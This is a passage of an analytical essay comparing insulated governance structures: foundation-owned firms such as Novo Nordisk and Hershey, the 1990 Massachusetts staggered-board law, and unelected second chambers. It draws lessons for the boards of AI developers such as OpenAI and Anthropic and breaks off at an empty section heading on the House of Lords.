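A foundation can hold a company's voting shares indefinitely, whereas a founder eventually dies or sells. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker behind Ozempic and Wegovy, and a charitable trust controls the American chocolate company Hershey. Outside investors cannot dismiss the people who run the foundation or the trust, but this protection has not always made them patient. In 2025 the foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's shareholder-elected directors because it wanted faster commercial change. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell Hershey, until Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them.

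### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a non-profit that controls a business and has no owners of its own. Such foundations typically also give money to good causes, but Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, explains that they put the business first. Carlsberg, Robert Bosch and Rolex all have such owners. The arrangement is particularly common in Denmark. It was once common in the United States too, but tax and other rules have almost eliminated it there since 1969.

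The Danish Business Authority, a public regulator, checks that foundations that own companies follow the law and their own charters, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board Competency Profile*. The regulator therefore does part of the supervision that shareholders would do elsewhere.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association*, its charter, make control of the company very hard to give up:

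- The foundation may never sell its holding company, Novo Holdings, and must stop Novo Holdings from selling the Novo Nordisk shares that carry extra votes.
- It may give up voting control, for example in a merger, only if its board thinks this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Two-thirds of the board must agree, and so must the Danish foundation authority.
- Changing the foundation's purposes or dissolving it takes a unanimous board, on top of whatever the law requires.
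- Sitting members elect new ones by a two-thirds majority. Members serve one-year terms and can be re-elected until they turn 75. Employees' representatives on the board have no part in nominating the others.

Requiring the authority's consent is a stronger safeguard than the rule at OpenAI, where the foundation only has to notify California's attorney general before a change of control.

The first purpose listed in the foundation's charter is to provide "a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis. The later purposes are medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals and other scientific and humanitarian work. Commercial success is therefore part of the mission, and the charter contains no instruction for directors to sacrifice profit for public health.

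### Control with 28% of the capital

Novo Nordisk has two classes of shares. According to the company, as of November 2024, an A share carried ten times as many votes as a B share of the same face value, and Novo Holdings owned all the A shares.

| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Holdings, A shares | 24.07% | 76.02% |
| Novo Holdings, B shares | 3.98% | 1.26% |
| All other shareholders, B shares | 71.95% | 22.72% |

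Novo Holdings, which the foundation wholly owns, manages the foundation's investments and votes its shares in Novo Nordisk. The foundation must make sure that Novo Holdings follows the charter.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation promised to use its votes with restraint. Its policy, set out in *Ownership* (2024), described an "arm's length relationship" with the company. The foundation would nominate two directors and support a chair independent of the foundation and an independent majority on the board.

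Other investors cannot vote out Novo Nordisk's directors, but the foundation can replace every director whom shareholders elect. Strictly speaking, the insulated board is therefore the foundation's own rather than Novo Nordisk's. The company's Danish employees elect four more directors, and the foundation has no vote on them.

### The foundation replaces the company's board

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021 and became Europe's most valuable company. It then lost ground in the United States to its rival Eli Lilly and to cheaper copies of its drugs. By May 2025 its share price had fallen 53% in a year, and the foundation had told the company's board that it was dissatisfied, according to *Ozempic CEO's exit from Novo started with Teams call surprise* (Kresge, 2025). On a video call that the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, had expected to be routine, board chair Helge Lund told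 him he needed to go. Jørgensen said he had always felt strong support from the board until then. Novo Nordisk had had only five chief executives in about a century.

His successor, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and soon announced 9,000 job cuts. Both the foundation and Lund's board supported him, but they disagreed about who should oversee him. Novo Nordisk (2025) said the board had offered to add selected new skills to its membership while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a more extensive change. Since the foundation held most of the votes, the board called a special shareholder meeting. Lund and six other directors did not stand for election.

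Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016. He argued that the directors had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market and had let the company expand too much even as growth slowed. Hipwell and Parker (2025) report in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* that he called this "a huge failure". BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that the foundation also considered the board too cautious about changing management and wanted more focus on direct sales to patients. In a press release, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) argued that the market was moving too fast to wait for the annual meeting in March. According to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*, Sørensen conceded to analysts that such judgements are easier in hindsight.

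At the meeting on 14 November, Sørensen became chair of the company while remaining chair of the foundation. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were then independent. This broke the foundation's own policy of having an independent chair and an independent majority. Its charter requires neither, so the Danish Business Authority probably had little ground to object. Independent directors regained a majority in 2026, with five of the eight shareholder-elected seats, but Sørensen was still chair. He intends to stay for two to three years, and told investors that this was "not at all" the governance the foundation wanted for the future, according to BioSpace.

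The foundation held 77% of the votes, so other shareholders could register their unease but not change the results. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder according to Reuters (2025), abstained on the new directors. Chopping (2026) reports in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* that the fund abstained again on Sørensen's re-election in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection.

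The foundation did not have to please the stock market, yet it pressed for a new chief executive, new directors and quicker action in the largest market, as an impatient investor might have done. A fall in the share price on this scale could have attracted a hostile bidder at an ordinary company, but at Novo Nordisk the pressure came from the owner. Sales still grew by 10% in 2025 at constant exchange rates, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*, so the company was not close to collapse.

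Moving quickly may still have served the company's long-term interests. Doctors who switch to a rival's drug during a shortage may never switch back, and a board that waits for certainty could lose the market for years. The foundation also depends partly on the company's profits. Novo Nordisk and Novonesis brought in 15.4 billion kroner for Novo Holdings in 2025, and the foundation awarded about 10 billion kroner in grants in 2024. The dispute therefore suggests that a permanent owner can act abruptly, in a direction that depends on its mandate and the people who interpret it, but it is weak evidence that foundations are impatient by nature.

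Sørensen's two posts create a difficulty similar to that created by the overlap between OpenAI's boards. If Novo Nordisk's recovery fails, the foundation will have to judge a company board led by the foundation's own chair. The foundation could criticise the directors more easily when the company had an independent chair, and Lund's board still had to give way.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

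The Milton Hershey School Trust supports a boarding school in Hershey, Pennsylvania, which the chocolate company's founder meant for orphans. In 2002 the trust owned about a third of Hershey Foods' equity and held about three-quarters of the votes, according to Education Week (2002). The shares were worth about $4.7 billion and made up 53% of the trust's assets. On 25 July the trustees announced that they were exploring a sale, saying this was part of their duty to diversify and protect the trust's assets. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, later offered $12.5 billion for the company, according to Fortune (2016).

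Former pupils, town residents and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed the sale almost at once. Fisher warned of a devastating loss of jobs and tax revenue. Many residents also saw the company as part of the town's identity. August Memmi, a local official, later told Florida Trend that "our parents and our grandparents worked for Milton Hershey", and that losing the name would take away part of the community.

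Fisher asked the county's Orphans' Court, which oversees charitable trusts, to make the trustees explain why a sale should not need the court's approval. His deputy, Jerry Pappert, argued that the trustees had "no accountability to the deed of trust" for their investment decision, Levy reports in *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*. In September, Judge Warren Morgan temporarily barred any deal because it could irreparably harm the town, according to PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale*.

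The trustees appealed. Their lawyer, Jack Stover, told the appeal judges that Fisher was claiming unprecedented authority over a charitable trust and intruding on the trustees' lawful powers. Pappert replied that the evidence contradicted any need to sell the company, according to Fox News. The appeal court upheld the injunction on 18 September, less than two months after the trustees announced their plan. The trustees settled with Fisher and voted not to sell, as Komoroski recounts in a law article.

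### What the attorney general achieved, and for whom

Fisher stopped the sale, one of the largest decisions the trustees could make, by objecting to its effect on the town. He did not have to prove that the trustees had enriched themselves, and they gave up before the court had decided whether a sale required its approval. A delay may be enough for an enforcer to stop a sale, because the buyer can lose interest and public opposition can grow while the case continues.

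The attorney general then went back to court to seek a binding commitment not to sell, according to Just Food. Judge Morgan dismissed his own injunction because there was no longer a sale to block, but he ordered the trust to give the attorney general "prompt written notice" of any future plan to sell its controlling stake. PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Slams Hershey Trust* reports that Morgan also accused the trust's members of losing interest in its charitable purpose.

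As at OpenAI, few people other than the attorney general could have brought such a case. According to the Capital Research Center, which investigates charities, a court later held that the school's alumni association had no standing to challenge the trust's decisions, however sincere its concern.

Fisher's critics argue that he protected the wrong people. He was running for governor, and Hershey's residents could vote for him, unlike the children the trust supported. He told the court that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls this argument novel and claims it turned basic principles of trust law "upside down". On the usual view, the trustees owed their duty to the school, and a safer, more varied portfolio could have served its pupils better than continuing to own one company.

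The law professors Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimate in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. They used an event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with the movement predicted from the wider market. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 when investors learned of the possible sale, and dropped to $65.00 after the trustees abandoned it. The trust owned only about a third of the shares, so its part of the loss would have been about $900 million if it fell equally on every share. The Capital Research Center instead treats the whole sum as a loss to the school's endowment.

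Klick and Sitkoff also conclude that the intervention left society worse off. That is harder to establish from share prices, which don't measure what workers or the town would have lost from a sale. If a buyer planned to save money by closing local factories, some of the shareholders' gain would have come from losses to the town. The $2.7 billion is a good reason to ask what the public gained from Fisher's intervention, but it doesn't show whether the sale should have gone ahead.

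The timing of the election also does not prove that Fisher acted to win votes. Two courts sided with him, and an attorney general with no political ambitions might also have objected to the sudden sale of a town's main employer. But his case shows how much freedom an enforcer has when a charity's purpose can cover several groups. An enforcer with a mandate to protect humanity would have even more freedom, and would still answer to the voters of one state. California's attorney general secured advance notice of any plan to move OpenAI's headquarters out of California, a concern more about his state than about humanity.

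Fisher blocked the sale, but the trust was still not well run, a problem that is much harder for an attorney general to fix. By 2016 it had dismissed an executive who pleaded guilty to wire fraud connected with campaign contributions. It had also dismissed its chief compliance officer after his letter about the trust's internal feuds leaked. According to Fortune, Hershey shares made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments by then, so the school depended on the company even more than when the trustees had tried to diversify.

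### Research on foundation-owned companies

Larger comparisons are a better guide to how foundations normally behave than scandals and boardroom disputes, which attract attention because they are unusual. Thomsen and three co-authors found that foundation-owned companies kept the same owners for longer, replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

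These findings fit the idea that foundations protect companies from short-term pressure, but each has more than one explanation. Infrequent changes of management may reflect patience or weak supervision. Sørensen complained of weak supervision at Novo Nordisk, a company known for its stability. Low debt helps a company through a bad year, so it may explain some of the longer survival. Low debt may also reflect a lack of alternatives, because a foundation that must keep control has to limit the company's sales of voting shares. Drug makers and brewers can pay for much of their growth from profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic rely on investors, so they could not easily copy this cautious financing.

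The evidence on profitability is more mixed. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compared foundation-owned companies with matched family firms. The foundation-owned companies financed themselves more conservatively and performed somewhat worse financially. They hired and dismissed staff at about the same rate, which does not support the hope that foundations protect jobs. The comparison with family firms matters because a family with its own fortune at stake may watch managers more closely than a foundation or scattered shareholders would.

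Danish researchers have tended to view foundation ownership more favourably. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* examined Danish companies from 1996 to 1999, using risk-adjusted stock returns and Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. The study describes this as a demanding test because foundations do not necessarily try to maximise shareholder value. If investors still value foundation-owned companies highly, the structure presumably has other advantages. An overview, *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations*, suggests that efficient business may need the profit motive less than people commonly assume, but it calls converting all companies to foundation ownership a bad idea.

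None of these measures records whether a company gave up profit to protect the public. The studies can be used to rebut the objection that companies without ordinary owners must fail, but they provide little evidence about whether a foundation would delay a risky AI model.

### Successful companies are the ones that get foundations

All these comparisons are subject to selection bias. Founders usually donate companies that are already thriving, and companies that fail early leave nothing to donate, so the companies that foundations own may have been stronger from the start.

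An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Of 100 companies, 50 are strong and have a 90% chance of surviving for twenty years, and 50 are weak and have a 50% chance. The founders of ten strong companies give them to foundations, which have no effect on survival. Nine of those ten should survive. Of the other 90 companies, 36 strong and 25 weak ones should survive, or about 68%. Foundation ownership would therefore appear to raise survival by 22 percentage points.

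Researchers can reduce this bias by matching each foundation-owned company with a conventional one of similar size, age and industry. But they cannot match companies on what the founder privately knew about the company's prospects, or on the management habits that made it successful before the gift. The bias can also make foundation ownership look worse than it is, because some founders may choose a foundation when they have no capable heir, and their companies would face a difficult succession under any owner.

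Following one company over time avoids comparing unlike companies but has its own problems. In *Foundation Ownership at Novo Nordisk*, Thomsen (2016) reported that the company had outperformed Eli Lilly, Sanofi and the S&P 500 over the previous decades, and had apparently benefited from a long commitment to diabetes care. By October 2025, under the same owner, its shares had fallen 56% in twelve months and Lilly had overtaken it. The foundation's ownership cannot by itself explain both the rise and the fall. To separate the effect of a governance structure from the quality of the companies that adopt it, researchers need cases in which companies did not choose the structure, such as the staggered boards that Massachusetts imposed by law in 1990.

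## Shielding directors from shareholders: the Massachusetts law of 1990

In April 1990 Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on public companies incorporated in the state, to help one of them fight off a hostile bid. Daines, Li and Wang (2021) found in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* that the newly protected companies invested more in research over the next seven years. Their market value relative to their assets also rose by about 14% compared with similar companies elsewhere. Studies of larger companies have linked staggered boards to lower value, higher value or no clear change. Their results differ largely because they use different methods to account for most companies choosing their own board structure.

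### Why weak companies may have strong defences

Directors have most reason to want protection when they expect a hostile bid, which is more likely after a company's share price has fallen. In *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2018), Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon found that US companies with slow sales growth, thin profit margins and poor past returns were more likely to have staggered boards. Companies with staggered boards would therefore be worth less on average even if the boards did no harm.

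The Massachusetts law gives researchers a way around much of this problem.

### A hostile bid for a sandpaper maker

On 16 March 1990 the British industrial group BTR offered $75 a share for the Norton Company, a Massachusetts maker of sandpaper and ceramics. The offer was 50% above Norton's share price a month earlier, but Norton's directors opposed the sale.

Norton had a poison pill, a rule that lets other shareholders buy new shares at a steep discount if anyone acquires a large stake, typically 10% to 20%, without the board's approval. The new shares dilute the bidder's holding so much that the purchase becomes prohibitively expensive. But directors can cancel a pill, so BTR also asked shareholders to elect new directors at the coming annual meeting. A bidder can replace the board this way in weeks if all the seats are up for election. A staggered board would add at least a year, and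 few bidders will wait that long.

Norton's managers warned of layoffs and cuts to research, and asked the state legislature for help. Politicians denounced a "second British invasion". Both houses passed the law on 17 April, in an emergency session that few members attended, and Governor Michael Dukakis signed it the next day. The law gave Norton's directors time to find a higher bid, and less than two weeks later the company agreed to be bought by the French company Saint-Gobain.

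The law, Massachusetts General Court's *Section 50A*, gave directors staggered three-year terms. Shareholders could remove them only for cause, and the remaining directors filled any vacancy. A board could opt out of the law and opt back in at any time. Shareholders could not vote to opt out until 1992, and then they needed two-thirds of each class of stock. A later statute, Massachusetts General Court's *Section 8.06*, keeps staggered boards as the default for public companies.

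### How the protected companies changed

Daines and colleagues identified 57 Massachusetts companies that had no staggered board before the law, about half of them in information technology. They matched each one with two companies that were incorporated outside Massachusetts and Delaware and also had no staggered board. The matches were in the same sector and had similar assets, age and market valuation. The legislature had acted because of Norton's crisis, so the law's timing had little to do with how these 57 companies were doing.

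The study compared 1984–1990 with 1991–1997 and subtracted the change in the matched companies from the change in the Massachusetts ones. An economic boom that lifted both groups equally would therefore not affect the result. Before the law, Tobin's Q (market value relative to assets) averaged about 1.6 in both groups, and the two groups' values had moved together.

| Outcome | All 57 companies | Young or research-intensive companies | Young or research-intensive companies followed by stock analysts |
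|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin's Q | +14.3% | +17.7% | +25.3% |
| Spending on equipment and research | +9.4% | +13.2% | +18.8% |
| Successful patent applications | +10.1% | +13.0% | +23.1% |
| Patents weighted by later citations | +33.2% | +35.9% | +50.7% |

Tobin's Q hardly changed at companies that were neither young nor research-intensive. Daines and colleagues think protection helps most when outsiders cannot easily judge a project and analysts are watching every quarter, because it gives directors more time to prove a research programme's worth.

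The law may also have attracted a different kind of shareholder. Institutional ownership rose by 4.3 percentage points, from an average of 25.8% before the law, and a growing part of it belonged to institutions that keep large, stable stakes. Some of the extra patience may therefore have come from shareholders rather than directors.

Massachusetts companies might have prospered in the 1990s for other reasons, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 33 companies in the state that already had staggered boards or shares with extra votes. These companies showed no significant gain over their own matched group. The researchers also compared the 57 companies only with Californian ones, which were also well placed to benefit from the technology boom, and found almost the same gain as in the original comparison. The estimated gain in Tobin's Q fell to 11% when they excluded the 16 companies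 whose boards had opted out.

These checks make a local boom a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. Only ten of the 33 comparison companies were in information technology, so something that helped young technology companies in Massachusetts could have gone unnoticed. The study also depends on one law in one state, so its evidence is weaker than it might seem from the count of 57 companies.

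Earlier work by Daines found that the affected companies' share prices fell when the law passed. According to Amihud and colleagues, Mick Swartz found no significant reaction overall but a 16% fall at companies without other takeover defences in their charters. Daines and colleagues suggest that investors needed time to learn what staggered boards were worth. That is plausible, because poison pills were still fairly new, but a gain that builds up over years is harder to attribute to a law than an immediate one.

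### Two ways of comparing companies

The best-known evidence against staggered boards comes from comparing different companies at the same time. Bebchuk and Cohen (2005), in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, found that companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q. Amihud and colleagues put the difference at roughly 17%. The difference appeared when the company's charter established the staggered board, but not when only the bylaws did, which shareholders can change without the directors' agreement.

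Low value might lead to staggered boards rather than result from them, so Bebchuk and Cohen also looked at companies whose boards were already staggered in 1990 and at their value in later years. Shareholders could not undo the staggering on their own, and they seldom approved new staggered boards in the 1990s, so later setbacks could not explain why the companies had them. But companies that were already weak in 1990 might have stayed weak, and Bebchuk and Cohen called their evidence of causation only "suggestive".

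The effect of blocked takeovers seems too small to explain such a large difference. Bates, Becher and Lemmon, whose work Amihud and colleagues discuss, estimated that a company's value would rise by only 1.1% if its staggered board no longer deterred bidders.

Cremers, Litov and Sepe instead followed the same companies over time in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (2017). Value tended to rise after a company adopted a staggered board and fall after it removed one, according to a summary by two of the researchers (*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). The link was strongest at innovative companies and those that depended on a large customer or a strategic alliance. A customer may be more willing to rely on a supplier if a new owner cannot suddenly take over and change the supplier's strategy.

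They did not find a stronger link at companies with more short-term investors. If staggered boards worked mainly by protecting directors from impatient shareholders, these companies should have benefited most. The finding suggests that part of the benefit came from reassuring business partners. AI developers usually make a different argument for insulating directors.

An invented example shows how both sets of results can come from the same companies. A strong company has a Tobin's Q of 2.0 and no staggered board. A weak one has a Q of 1.0, adopts a staggered board, and rises to 1.1. Comparing the two companies afterwards suggests that a staggered board lowers Q by 45%, while following the weak company over time suggests that it raises Q by 10%.

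Following a company over time removes the effect of anything about it that stays the same, such as its industry or its founder's talent, but not the effect of things that change at the same time as the board. The weak company might have hired a better chief executive in the same year, and that hire might have caused the whole gain.

Removals raise the same problem and are far more common. Amihud and colleagues counted 297 removals and only 61 adoptions. Harvard Law School's Shareholder Rights Project, which helped institutional investors campaign against staggered boards, targeted 129 large companies, and 121 of them removed their staggered boards. Catan and Klausner, whom Daines and colleagues cite, argue that the value of large companies was already declining at the time. If so, the removals would appear to have caused a decline that had already begun.

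Cremers and colleagues also used the Massachusetts law, but their results are less convincing. Companies in the state gained value on average, but Daines and colleagues report that those the law newly protected gained no more than the rest, which would be odd if the law had caused the gain. They attribute the result to the choice of comparison companies, which came from a database of larger businesses and were poor matches for small, young ones.

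### Later re-analyses

Amihud and colleagues reproduced both conflicting results with data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013, then showed that both were fragile.

Using Bebchuk and Cohen's variables, they found that companies with staggered boards were worth about 2% less. When they also controlled for growth, profit margins and how easily the shares traded, the difference shrank to 1.5% and was no longer statistically significant. It fell close to zero after they accounted for the company's other takeover defences. When they followed companies over the whole period, they found, much as Cremers and colleagues had, that companies with staggered boards were worth about 2.5% to 4% more. But when they split the period in two to allow for changes in the companies, they found no significant effect in either half.

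Staggered boards may still have an effect. Each half of the data contains fewer companies that changed their boards, so a modest effect would be harder to detect. The average may also hide opposite effects at different companies, as Amihud and colleagues think it does.

Daines and colleagues found signs of this in a larger set of companies. Staggered boards were associated with about 11% higher value at small, young companies that investors found hard to assess, and about 3% lower value at other companies. This comparison has the usual selection problem, but it fits the Massachusetts results. Daines and colleagues suggest that young companies should have staggered boards that expire as the companies mature. Anthropic plans almost the reverse, since its board will become staggered only after the founders' special share lapses.

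Two Delaware court rulings provided another natural experiment. In 2010 one ruling weakened staggered boards at some companies, and several weeks later another restored their strength. Cohen and Wang (2013), in *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?*, concluded from share price movements that investors thought the boards reduced value. Amihud and Stoyanov adjusted the data and methods and found no significant effect, but Cohen and Wang (2017) defended their conclusion in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*.

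Wang also worked on the Massachusetts study. The two findings can both be right, because the Delaware effect was concentrated at companies above about $1 billion in market value, while most of the Massachusetts companies were small. Like the Massachusetts companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are young, dependent on research and hard to value, but they are far larger, so it is unclear which finding applies better to them.

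### Independent directors

Reformers have more often tried to improve boards by adding independent directors. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) tested whether this worked at large US companies. It measured independence as the proportion of independent directors on a board minus the proportion of insiders. A board of ten with seven independent directors, two executives and the company's outside lawyer would score 0.7 minus 0.2, or 0.5.

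Companies with higher scores for board independence did not perform better over the long term. Unprofitable companies tended to make their boards more independent, which could hide a benefit if only troubled companies made the change. But Bhagat and Black found no evidence that it helped those companies.

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, new US rules required independent boards. Companies could no longer choose freely, but the rules still didn't give researchers a fully clear test of the effect of independence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) explains that some companies complied by reclassifying existing directors. This raised the proportion of independent directors but left the same people, with the same relationships, making the decisions. The article describes clean evidence on the average effect of the rules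 as "limited and contested".

More independence might not help. A director can pass the formal test of independence and still be a friend of the chief executive, or know too little about the business to challenge a report. Companies also differ in what they need, and replacing an engineer with a respected outsider may improve oversight of the accounts while weakening oversight of the product. An AI developer's board could easily face this trade-off, because many of the people who understand its models best work for the company or its rivals.

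### Market value and harm to outsiders

None of these studies measured whether protected or independent directors did less harm to the public. Daines and colleagues acknowledge that the Massachusetts law may have hurt some stakeholders even though it raised companies' value, and they did not try to estimate its effect on society as a whole.

Tobin's Q reflects harm to outsiders only if investors expect it to cost the company money, such as through lawsuits or lost customers. If a board turned down a profitable but dangerous product, the company's Q might fall, and the decision would count against the board. Patent measures have a similar limitation because a count of useful inventions does not record what people later do with them. A study of restraint would need to measure other outcomes, such as accidents, product recalls or regulatory penalties.

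The law also led the Massachusetts companies to invest more. An AI developer could spend the extra money on safety research, or just as easily on training a more powerful model. The law protected directors' seats but didn't give directors a public mission, so the results are weak evidence of what directors would do if they had both.

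## Second chambers shielded from elections: the House of Lords and the Canadian Senate

Members of Britain's House of Lords and Canada's Senate review the work of elected politicians but never face an election. Unlike company boards, they debate and vote in public, so outsiders can see what they changed. They often persuade governments to amend bills, but they nearly always give way if the elected chamber insists. In 2025 the Lords defeated the British government five times over AI and copyright. They wanted a law requiring AI developers to disclose their training material, but the government agreed only to produce a report by a deadline.

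About 80 countries have a second chamber, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. Voters or regional governments choose the members of many of these chambers. The British and Canadian chambers are more like an insulated board, because nobody can remove their members for how they vote.

### Madison's case for a slower chamber

The classic defence of a second chamber comes from the campaign to ratify the US Constitution. State legislatures were to choose senators for six-year terms, while voters elected the House of Representatives every two years. James Madison (1788) gave several reasons for having both chambers in *The Federalist 62*, which Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written.

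If two bodies must agree to every law, corrupting one is not enough to pass a bad law. Madison thought this protection was stronger the more the two bodies differed. He also believed that large assemblies give in to "sudden and violent passions", so the body meant to restrain them should be smaller and its members should serve longer. Long service would also teach senators how to make laws, which mattered to Madison because he blamed America's bad laws on "the heads rather than the hearts" of the people who wrote them. He also argued that a stable chamber would encourage investment by making policy more predictable, since merchants will not invest if next year's law may ruin them.

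Madison's most surprising argument, in *Federalist, no. 63*, is that longer terms can make politicians more accountable. He compared a short-lived assembly to a steward hired for one year, who can't fairly be held responsible for improvements that take six. When a result takes years to appear, voters can't tell which of several assemblies caused it, but they can hold a body responsible if it lasts long enough to finish the work.

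Madison expected a senate to "suspend the blow" when an angry public demanded something it would soon regret. He also thought the community's "cool and deliberate sense" should prevail in the end, so the senate's task was to gain time.

Madison's opponents feared that such a senate would turn into a "tyrannical aristocracy". He replied that people can abuse liberty as well as power, which was true but did not explain how anyone would correct a bad senate. His historical evidence was thin. He named Sparta, Rome and Carthage as the only long-lived republics, and all three had senates, but they differed from failed republics in many other ways. Carthage also had an inner council that filled its own vacancies, as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do. Madison himself thought these ancient examples unfit for America to copy.

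### Sieyès's dilemma

Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman and leading theorist of the French Revolution, is usually credited with the objection that a second chamber is superfluous if it agrees with the first and harmful if it disagrees.

According to Rubinelli's *Sieyès versus Bicameralism* (2019), Sieyès thought that a second chamber violated equality and would fail to limit power. He feared that two chambers would block each other until a despot took advantage of the deadlock. He preferred a single assembly that debated in separate groups, so that one skilled speaker could not sway everyone, and then counted all the votes together.

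The method of counting votes can decide whether a bill passes. Suppose two groups of 100 members vote on a bill, and it wins by 90 to 10 in one but loses by 45 to 55 in the other. The bill fails if the groups are separate chambers that must both approve it, but it passes by 135 to 65 under Sieyès's method, which adds their votes together.

A second chamber can be useful whether or not it agrees with the first. Its agreement after serious examination gives people more reason to trust a law, and its disagreement may reveal a mistake that the first chamber is glad to correct. Ministers who expect an objection may also improve a bill before introducing it. But Sieyès is right that agreement adds nothing when the same people, with the same information, sit in both bodies, as most directors of OpenAI's foundation and company do.

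### Hayek's fifteen-year terms

The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted much stronger insulation. He thought that elected politicians win support by granting favours to organised groups, which then back one another's demands. Reason's *The Political Order of a Free People* describes this as a slide towards interest-group warfare. Hayek proposed that one assembly run the government's services and another make only general laws that bound everyone, including the government. Econlib's *Legal Safeguards Against Omnipotent Lawmakers* explains that he considered these tasks too different for one assembly.

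Hayek's *Law, Legislation and Liberty* proposes a lawmaking assembly whose members would serve a single fifteen-year term. People would vote for it once in their lives, at about 45, and choose from candidates of the same age. One-fifteenth of the seats would come up for election each year, so a new political movement would have to win eight elections in a row to gain a majority.

Hayek's ban on re-election removes members' incentive to please whoever decides whether they stay. Anthropic's trustees still have that incentive, because they serve one-year terms and need their colleagues' support to remain. Hayek also worried about what members would do after their terms, and proposed guaranteeing them a neutral public post, such as lay judge. A similar rule would have prevented the difficulty that arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust to become an executive of the company.

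No country has tried Hayek's plan, so its effects are guesswork. Jerram (2026) finds that Hayek consistently worried about groups capturing a constitution, but notes that he kept revising his model and that it can seem "scattered and weak" by his usual standards. Fifteen years without an election would make lawmakers as independent of the rest of the public as of interest groups.

### What a veto changes

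A veto can alter a decision even if nobody uses it. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. In a hypothetical example, policies lie on a line from 0 to 10, the current law is at 2, and the first chamber wants 8. Each chamber prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal, and the second chamber can only accept or reject what the first proposes. The first chamber will therefore propose the policy closest to 8 that the second will accept.

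| Second chamber's ideal | Policies it accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None above 2 | The law stays at 2 |
| 4 | 2 to 6 | The law moves to 6 |
| 6 | 2 to 10 | The law moves to 8 |

In the middle row, the second chamber never rejects a bill, yet the law ends up at 6, two points lower than the first chamber wanted. A law at 6 is as far from the second chamber's ideal as the old law was, so the second chamber is indifferent between them, and the example assumes that it then accepts the bill. In the last row, the veto makes no difference, even though the chambers disagree.

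A veto can only preserve the existing policy. If the second chamber in this example wanted the law at 10, its veto could not push the law beyond 8, because rejecting the bill would leave the law at 2. For the same reason, directors who can stop a release cannot use that power to start a safety programme, unless management wants the release enough to bargain.

In many parliaments, a bill shuttles between the chambers until they agree or a rule ends the exchange. Austria allows one round, France two and Italy any number, according to Tsebelis and Money (1997) in *Introduction to Part II* of their book on second chambers. They treat the exchange as a bargain in which the chamber more impatient to finish gets less of what it wants.

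The size of the effect depends on who has the last word. Suppose that two chambers are dividing 100 points and take turns to make offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay costs the first chamber 10% of whatever it eventually gets, but costs the second only 2%. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Write *g* for the first chamber's share when it makes the offer, and *c* for the second chamber's share when it does:

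- 1 − *g* = 0.98*c*
- 1 − *c* = 0.90*g*

Solving these gives *g* = 0.02 ÷ 0.118, or about 17%. The first chamber, which makes the opening offer, keeps only 17 points because it is less patient. But if it could impose its own version after one more round, waiting would be worth 90 points to it, and it would give up at most 10. The second chamber would then hold a suspensive veto, a power to delay a decision and force reconsideration but not to block it permanently. Its influence depends on how much the other side loses from the delay.

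Tsebelis and Money (1997), in *The outcomes of intercameral bargaining*, tested their model on France, where the Senate's make-up changed little while control of the National Assembly passed between left and right. The model predicts more rounds of bargaining when one chamber is unsure how impatient the other is. According to Wikisum's *Tsebelis and Money*, a set of student notes whose editor does not vouch for them, the researchers concluded that even a weak upper house can gain influence by being patient, and that its members' wisdom does not explain its successes. They had too few cases to prove cause and effect, according to the notes. If Tsebelis and Money are right, Madison was mistaken about the source of a senate's power, though its members' knowledge could still affect how well they use it.

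An extra chamber doesn't necessarily mean fewer laws. Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* points out that American second chambers can start bills as well as block them. *Temporal Strategies* (Garwe, Engst and colleagues, 2022) argues that governments speed up or delay bills when control of the second chamber is about to change. Executives at an AI developer could similarly hurry a launch before a sceptical director joins the board.

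### How the House of Lords can delay a law

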